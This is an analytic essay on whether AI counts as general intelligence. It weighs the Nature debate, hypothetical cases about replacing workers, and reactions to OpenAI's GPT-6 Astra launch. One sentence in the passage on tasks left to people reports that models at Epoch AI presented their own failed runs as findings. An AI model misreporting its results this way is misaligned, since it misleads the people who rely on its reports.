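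The difference matters after training too, because opponents change their tactics. AlphaStar could beat a professional in a best-of-five match, but Bouchard expects the professional to win a best-of-100 match played over a month by finding the program's weaknesses while it stays the same. Bouchard argues that when we say a person has a skill, we assume she can adapt it.

This seems to contradict Bouchard's view of the slow scenario. If a long list of skills isn't general intelligence, it's unclear why partly automating seven occupations would be AGI. The two positions are consistent only if the AI in the scenario has skills in the human sense and can cope when the software, the customers or the musical fashions change. The scenario doesn't specify whether it can. If its skills were fixed, the AI would fail Bouchard's own test, however many occupations it partly automated.

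Part of Bouchard's evidence is out of date. Bouchard asked why language models, trained on nearly everything written, had not produced any correct and novel idea in a scientific or academic field. Within a year, an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm for 3-SAT without human input. This refutes the claim that these systems can't go beyond their training data, but it doesn't show how quickly they learn.

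GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct reply. In one maze game, ARC Prize gave the model a place to run its own code. It began with a program for finding a path, added rules for fighting guards, then modelled the patrols that moved around the maze, and checked its predictions against what happened. It did this without 60,000 years of practice at that game. (The human testers had no such tools, so this run isn't a fair comparison with people.)

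Bouchard could answer that these games have fixed rules and don't adapt to the player, whereas a StarCraft opponent studies the player and a client changes her mind. The games are also too short to show whether a model still benefits from something it learned months earlier. Those limits are fair, but the objection is much smaller than it was in 2025, when the question was whether AI could learn from a few examples at all. The question now is whether it can keep doing so for months in a setting that changes.

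Some researchers deny that learning speed matters so much. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks compare two chess masters who now play equally well, although one needed ten years to reach that level and the other needed one. The comparison works because chess has had nearly the same rules for centuries. If the rules changed every two years, the slower learner would never become a master. Learning speed therefore matters more in work that changes quickly, such as tax accounting, where the rules change every year.

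The second premise holds as a claim about evidence, but not as a law. A system that can do many different kinds of work is more likely to have general ability, and the evidence is stronger when the developer didn't train the system for that work and when the system learned it quickly.

### The debate in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that general ability is enough for an AI to count as AGI, and that current language models already qualify. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they don't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking, or performance beyond that of people. We consider humans generally intelligent even though no one is perfect or knows everything.

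They then sort the evidence into three tiers, much as we might when judging a stranger:

- At the level of the Turing test, a system can hold an adequate conversation. In one experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals in academic olympiads, solves problems at PhD level in several fields and reasons competently about practical matters.
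- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any people do.

Chen and colleagues thought that the best models had reached the first two levels. By the end of 2026, the models had made a good start on the third with the proofs in mathematics and computer science.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied in *Nature* and, at greater length, on Gary Marcus's website. They argue that success on tests, even many tests, isn't sufficient evidence of general intelligence, because the same behaviour can come from quite different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs that had people in them. The pigeons could also sort photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people.

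Their best example, which is closer to office work, is a 2025 experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. People and models often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models kept giving confident answers.

This defect would matter to an employer. It also weakens the claim that we have to look beyond behaviour, because testing difficult cases revealed the difference in behaviour. Chen and colleagues defend AI's false statements by noting that people have false memories too. A commenter on Daily Nous replied that a professor can usually tell you where her knowledge runs out. Both points are right, and we would learn more from testing whether AI can identify the limits of its knowledge than from counting its errors.

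Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, such as an estimate that AI will raise total productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years and a finding that few companies report meaningful returns. These figures are weak evidence about intelligence because they depend on how far companies have adopted AI as well as on what it can do. Even a brilliant new employee would produce little without access to the company's files.

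Some of the dispute is about what the terms mean. Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition, *a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do*. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that they later set aside tasks that involve controlling a body, although a human can do those. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

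That slip matters for the third premise. We ordinarily say a person has general intelligence even if she is below average at most things. An older essay, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, applies this idea to machines by comparing language models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by today's standards, but people could program it for many purposes, so we still recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. If AGI means generality of this kind, the third premise is true almost by definition, and AGI arrived years ago. If the term also implies roughly human-level performance, as it usually does, the definition has to specify which human to compare against.

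Chen and colleagues use an individual person as the standard. This demands less expertise than LEAP's definition, since no individual could do 90% of the work in every office occupation. But it is stricter about everyday abilities, because nearly every adult can remember what a colleague explained last month and notice when an instruction makes no sense. AI's abilities are so uneven that it can have better general knowledge than every accountant and still lack an ability that all accountants have. Chen and colleagues are right that perfection shouldn't be required, but their argument is weaker when they treat expert results as making up for missing ordinary abilities.

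### Four hard cases

Full replacement of workers would be *sufficient* for AGI if any AI that achieved it had to be generally intelligent, and *necessary* if no AI could be generally intelligent without achieving it. Each of four imagined cases gives a reason to doubt one of these claims.

In the first, a narrow machine fully replaces one occupation. This has already happened without AI, when automatic lifts replaced lift operators with a panel of buttons. A more sophisticated machine can be just as narrow. Marcus's favourite AI is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules and, he told an audience, according to R&D World, doesn't try to write sonnets. If a laboratory employed a person only to make such predictions, AlphaFold could replace that person completely.

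So replacing a narrow occupation isn't sufficient for AGI. The clinic-software engineer is harder to replace because, to do all of her work, AI would have to write code, negotiate with a sales team, remember what an important client dislikes and explain a failure to someone who is angry about it. Replacing her would be much better evidence of generality than replacing a thousand lift operators.

Now suppose instead that AI does half the work in every occupation and replaces nobody. Tereick's criterion would count this as modest progress, yet the AI would have a broader range than any person ever has. Requiring full replacement would hold AI to a higher standard than we hold people. Being unable to fly a plane doesn't mean a surgeon lacks general intelligence, and the same is true of an AI that can't sign an audit because the law requires a human signature.

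Whether this AI is AGI depends on what is in the half of job tasks it can't do. If surgeons keep their work because it takes hands, judges because the law requires a person, and nursery teachers because parents want one, AI's mental abilities could be complete. If people in every occupation are left with the same kind of task, such as noticing that they have answered the wrong question, then AI lacks an ability that all work needs. The tasks left to people in late 2026 looked somewhat like the second case. At OpenAI people still set priorities and judged results, at Epoch AI models presented their own failed runs as findings, and at many software companies review had become the main source of delay. These are only three examples, and all come from computer work.

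The third case is a product made of a thousand specialist programs behind one interface. Each program does the work of one occupation perfectly, and users can't tell that different programs handle their requests. The product could replace workers in all thousand occupations.

Tim Maudlin argues on Daily Nous that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent. In principle, an enormous look-up table could store a good reply to everything anyone might type, but he says only the people who filled it in would be intelligent. He accepts that the table would have to be larger than the visible universe, since his point is conceptual. He also claims that language models show an unintelligent system can be much smaller. But the two sides disagree about whether language models are unintelligent, so he can't use them as proof.

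A practical way to tell the difference is to ask the product for something that needs several of its specialities at once. A patient might want a letter disputing a hospital bill, which takes some law, some medicine and some accounting. A thousand specialists form 499,500 possible pairs, and even more groups of three, so nobody could prepare a program for each combination. If the product handles such requests well, some part of it has enough knowledge of every field to divide up the problem and combine the answers. The number of programs inside it then has no bearing on whether it is general. Marcus thinks a mind has many different parts, while Brockman is betting on a single model, and either design could turn out to be general.

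*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* defines AGI very strictly, as AI that matches people in reliability, adaptability and learning from few examples, and argues that only such a system could plausibly automate all human labour. In an economy that never changed, enough specialists would be a counterexample. But in a real economy new jobs appear and old ones change, so people would have to keep building new specialists, which is itself labour. To automate all labour and keep it automated, AI would have to learn new occupations by itself, which is close to what most people mean by general intelligence.

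Finally, imagine a company that puts an AI system into a job it has never seen and trains it like a new employee. The system gets the handbook, access to the files, a supervisor who answers questions, and corrections when it makes mistakes. After a month it does the job as well as a human recruit would. The company then moves it to a second, unrelated department and later to a third, with the same result each time. We would have strong reason to call this system AGI on its first day, before it had replaced anybody, so a system doesn't need to replace workers to be AGI.

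How the system remembers its training may not matter. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that the breakthrough in AI agents was their ability to write things down, and wondered whether AGI would have to learn continuously instead. Brockman called this a detail. He considers it more important that the system learns from its user and adapts, and said notes had gone "unreasonably far".

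Brockman also said that some of the instructions OpenAI had painstakingly written to teach models its way of working now made Astra perform worse. He took this as a sign that the model finds better ways on its own. He may well be right, but a new employee also has to learn local facts that can't be deduced. The booking company's AI, for example, can't work out that one clinic turned off its reminders after a complaint. A good version of this trial would include many such facts, change some of them in the second month, and count how often the supervisor had to repeat herself.

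### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". That spring he had put OpenAI at "70 to 80%" of the way there. He was vaguer in the Stratechery interview, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

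Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". By Roytburg's count, it was the third time he had declared it. He didn't define AGI this time, but in March he had described it as AI that could create a billion-dollar company. An AI agent could meet that definition by making an app that went viral and then died away. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. A single hit app is one success in one line of business, so an AI that met this definition could be more like the narrow machine than the trained employee.

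Huang also had a financial interest in the answer. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and sold the chips that trained Astra. This interest is a good reason to want evidence from someone else, but it doesn't make the claim false.

AGI Society looked for such evidence and published its assessment on 10 September. Neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so it compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, including Nils Nilsson's employment-based test. It found evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence, but also found that nobody had tested Astra directly on others. It also pointed out that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from a stronger internal model, and that Astra only helped to formalise and check it.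 Anyone who credits Astra with the proof is treating two systems as one, much as a user of the thousand specialists would.

Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, and Marcus devised one of the tests. They listed ten very different tasks and agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence that an AI was "general" in the sense meant by AGI. Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The consultancy Forrester objected in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

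Forrester is right about at least one of the tasks, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few educated adults could do. But the list also includes laughing at the right moments in a film, which most people can do, and mastering a new video game within hours, which many can. A system that failed at these would lack an ordinary ability. A low total could therefore mean that Astra isn't a genius or that it isn't general, and only the results for each task would show which.

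Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, was sceptical for a different reason. He said he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but how much each failure matters depends on which ability the model lacks. A trick question that fools a model may matter no more than an optical illusion that fools a person, whereas forgetting yesterday's instructions would affect nearly every job.

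*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, thought Astra had not achieved AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. She asked which humans AI must be smarter than, at what, and with what tools. These are the right questions, but if they have no answer, nobody can say whether Astra is AGI, which counts against a confident no as much as a confident yes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

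The economist Halperin suggested looking at interest rates instead. He told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to raise growth by one percentage point, real interest rates should rise by roughly as much, but Astra's release barely moved them. This is useful evidence about what investors expect from the economy. It doesn't show whether Astra is generally intelligent, because rates would also barely change if investors believed in AGI but expected companies to take decades to use it.

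Astra does quite well on the three premises. It does tasks in many different occupations, and its results in unfamiliar games suggest that it has more than a set of separately trained skills. It qualifies as general intelligence by Chen and colleagues' standard, and Brockman's personal verdict is defensible if he meant that standard. Whether it meets the new-employee standard is still open, because the games tested the first hours of learning and not the following months. Huang's flat announcement went beyond the evidence, because he gave no definition by which to judge it true or false.

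Brockman's remark about "most people's AGI threshold" is easier to check. Before Astra came out, LEAP's median expert thought it would take until around 2050, if it ever happened, for most of the panel to agree that AGI existed. If Brockman is right and the panel's views resemble most people's, those experts misjudged when they would agree by more than twenty years. The Forecasting Research Institute could test this by asking them again.
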